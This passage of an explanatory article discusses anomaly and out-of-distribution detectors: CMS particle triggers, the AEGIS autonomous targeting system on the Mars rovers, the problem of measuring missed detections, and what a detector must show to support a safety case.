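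In another test, one of these classifiers found the top quark, a known particle, in real data without labels, with a significance above ten standard deviations. By checking which measurements affected the score most, the physicists worked out that the unusual jets had a mass of about 173 gigaelectronvolts, three cores and a bottom quark, as expected for a top quark. This is good evidence that the method can find and describe a group that nobody has labelled. But the physicists already knew that the top quark was there and which masses to examine, which they wouldn't know for a new particle.

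### Choosing rocks without waiting for Earth

Operators normally send commands to the Mars rovers once per Martian day, so after a drive a rover may stand for hours in a place nobody on Earth has seen, with enough power and light to work but no instructions about what to measure. AEGIS uses this time. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

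1. It takes a picture with the rover's navigation camera and finds the outlines of rocks.
2. It measures each rock's brightness, size, shape and distance, and discards those that are unsuitable, for example because they are too small or too far away.
3. It ranks the rest by how well they match a profile that the scientists have set.
4. It points an instrument at the best match, usually to fire a laser that shows what the rock contains.

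On Perseverance, AEGIS's default profile favours light-coloured rock that is still where it formed. AEGIS is therefore not a novelty detector. A dark rock of a kind never found on Mars before would rank low if a pale one lay beside it. However, AEGIS chooses its next observation and carries it out without approval. Scientists decide beforehand whether to include AEGIS in the day's plan, what profile to use and which way to point the camera, and afterwards whether a result deserves more study.

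NASA JPL, which developed AEGIS, reports that the system had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance by May 11, 2026. Francis and colleagues report that during one 83-day drive by Perseverance, people chose 56 of the laser targets and AEGIS chose the other 56. AEGIS chose every target in 12 of the 48 plans sent to the rover in that period.

In AEGIS's first year on Curiosity, more than 93% of the targets it selected were of the preferred material. NASA JPL estimates that pointing the instrument blindly would have achieved about 24%. Over the first four years, AEGIS's rate was above 86%, and the estimate for blind pointing was below 20%. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they show only that AEGIS finds the kind of rock that scientists asked for. The blind-pointing figures are also estimates rather than results from a trial in which the rover alternated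 between the two methods.

A fair comparison with people would be harder to make. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) argues that the human team should have the same pictures and decision time as AEGIS, and should not know what the rover found later. In normal use, the alternative to AEGIS is often no targeted measurement. Curiosity's average number of laser shots per Martian day rose from 255 to 311 after AEGIS came into use. NASA JPL calls this a 25% increase, though the figures give 22%. Other changes in the mission could have contributed to the rise.

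AEGIS sometimes picks a poor target or none. Where there are few rocks, it may outline and measure a patch of pale soil instead. Once, the rover stopped on a slope with the sun in the camera's view, and AEGIS rejected every target it found because it couldn't estimate the distances reliably. The operators pointed the camera away from the west on later drives.

Some of the rocks AEGIS targeted had surprising compositions, including the highest chlorine concentration that Curiosity's laser instrument had measured and silica-rich material that formed in an ancient hot-water system in Perseverance's crater. AEGIS chose them by their appearance and had no information about their chemistry. Scientists recognised from the measurements that the rocks were unusual, and Curiosity's team followed up the chlorine finding. A system can contribute to discoveries by sampling more places, even if it can't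 tell which samples are new.

### Missed inputs leave no record

An operator who checks every flagged input learns how many flags were false but not how many unfamiliar inputs the detector missed. Suppose a detector flags 100 inputs and 20 of them are unfamiliar. The operator's records would be the same whether there were 25 unfamiliar inputs in total, in which case the detector missed a fifth of them, or 2,000, in which case it missed 99%.

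One remedy is for people to check a random sample of the inputs that the detector accepted. If they examine 1,000 and find nothing unfamiliar, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of all accepted inputs are unfamiliar. If the detector accepted a million inputs, it could still have missed about 3,000 unfamiliar ones. If it correctly flagged 500 unfamiliar inputs in the same period, it might have caught only one in seven.

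The zero-bias data at CMS serve this purpose for common events, because a random trigger keeps some of the collisions that every other trigger rejects. It keeps too few to do so for very rare events. Suppose an unknown process occurs once in a trillion collisions, or about once every seven hours. A random trigger that kept 1,000 collisions a second would record one example in roughly 32 years of continuous running. An anomaly trigger that kept the same number, and caught 30% of these events, would record about one a day. This difference makes anomaly triggers useful, but the rarity of such events also means that random sampling can't reveal the ones an anomaly trigger misses.

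Another remedy is to plant inputs with a known answer, such as the simulated signals and the top quark at CMS. Such tests accurately measure how often a system misses the kinds of input that the testers include, but the miss rate for something nobody thought of could be very different. For instance, the ODIN detector's miss rate varied widely from one set of unfamiliar pictures to another.

AEGIS leaves a better record than the triggers, because the navigation picture also shows the rocks it didn't choose. Scientists can check whether any of those rocks matched the profile better than the chosen one, but they can't tell whether any had a more interesting composition unless the rover measures them too.

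Operators also publish selectively. NASA JPL lists three notable discoveries on AEGIS targets, out of 889 targets on the two rovers, but gives no comparable count for targets that people chose. Without one, readers can't tell whether AEGIS finds surprising rocks more or less often than people do. Particle physicists are better about this, since CMS published its search even though it found nothing. Companies that sell a detector have less reason to publish such a result.

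The use of random selection as a baseline also varies. CMS compares its triggers with data from a random trigger, NASA JPL uses a calculated estimate, and Giacalone gives no comparison for GELATO. A random comparison is easy to make when storage is plentiful, but on Mars it would use instrument time that scientists want for rocks that interest them.

All five systems belong to publicly funded science, where a false alarm uses some disk space or a few minutes of a rover's day. Their record is weak evidence of how detectors perform in hospitals or cars, where a missed detection can injure someone. Medical image benchmarks have shown that the ranking of methods can change completely from one field to another.

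### What a detector needs to support a safety claim

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews what developers would have to show before relying on a detector for safety. Developers usually present this evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers claim safety, such as European roads with rain up to a certain intensity.

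Being outside this domain isn't the same as being outside the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, but the model may also not have learned a rare European sign that is inside the domain and appears in only a few training pictures. If the model failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it, which may also happen, a detector that compares inputs with the training data might accept that sign as familiar even though the model can't read it.

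Hodge and colleagues discuss several things that the developers need.

- They should set a measurable target before building the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. "A robust detector" is too vague to test.
- They should decide what the system will do after an alarm. It might call a human operator or switch to a slower, safer mode, and its design has to allow for this from the start.
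- The training data should cover the intended domain, have accurate labels and contain no examples from outside the domain.
- People independent of the developers should test the model, using data that played no part in training.
- The detector must be fast enough even in the worst case. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.
- Monitoring must continue after release. If conditions change, the developers may have to retrain both the model and the detector, and revise the safety case.

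They also object to papers that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that makes ten decisions a second and gets 99% of them right still makes 360 mistakes an hour. Whether those mistakes are dangerous depends on how the rest of the system handles them. An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. If a robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings, a black ceiling may trigger an alarm even though ceiling color is irrelevant to the task. Too many false alarms slow the system down, and its operators may stop trusting it.

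Verifying that a detector meets a measurable target is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of unfamiliar inputs, testers must test it on about 300 independent unfamiliar inputs and see no misses. The result applies only to inputs from the same source. Hodge and colleagues note that examples of the most dangerous situations are scarce and expensive, and that collecting them can be dangerous. They also list the gap between detecting near and far out-of-distribution inputs as an unsolved problem.

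AEGIS avoids some of these difficulties because its safety doesn't depend on recognising unfamiliar rocks. The main dangers are pointing the instrument at the sun and hitting the rover with the laser. Before AEGIS selects a target, it checks the direction against the positions of the sun and the rover's parts. The rover's flight software then checks every command separately and rejects unsafe ones. According to NASA JPL, no AEGIS command on Perseverance has triggered the flight software's protections. Hodge and colleagues likewise recommend several independent monitors, with OOD detection as only one of them. For a car in traffic, however, developers can't reduce the dangers to a few geometric rules.

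Standards give developers little specific guidance. Hodge and colleagues cite the view that current safety practices and standards don't adequately address autonomous systems, and report that the process for deciding whether a system is safe enough varies widely between fields. In general, a safety case needs approval before release, and its owners must maintain it while the system operates. Hodge and colleagues call for a standard that defines how to measure and test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in autonomous systems, and for common test data in fields other than image recognition. They also note that many machine-learning methods, including neural networks, lack the theoretical guarantees that safety certification needs.
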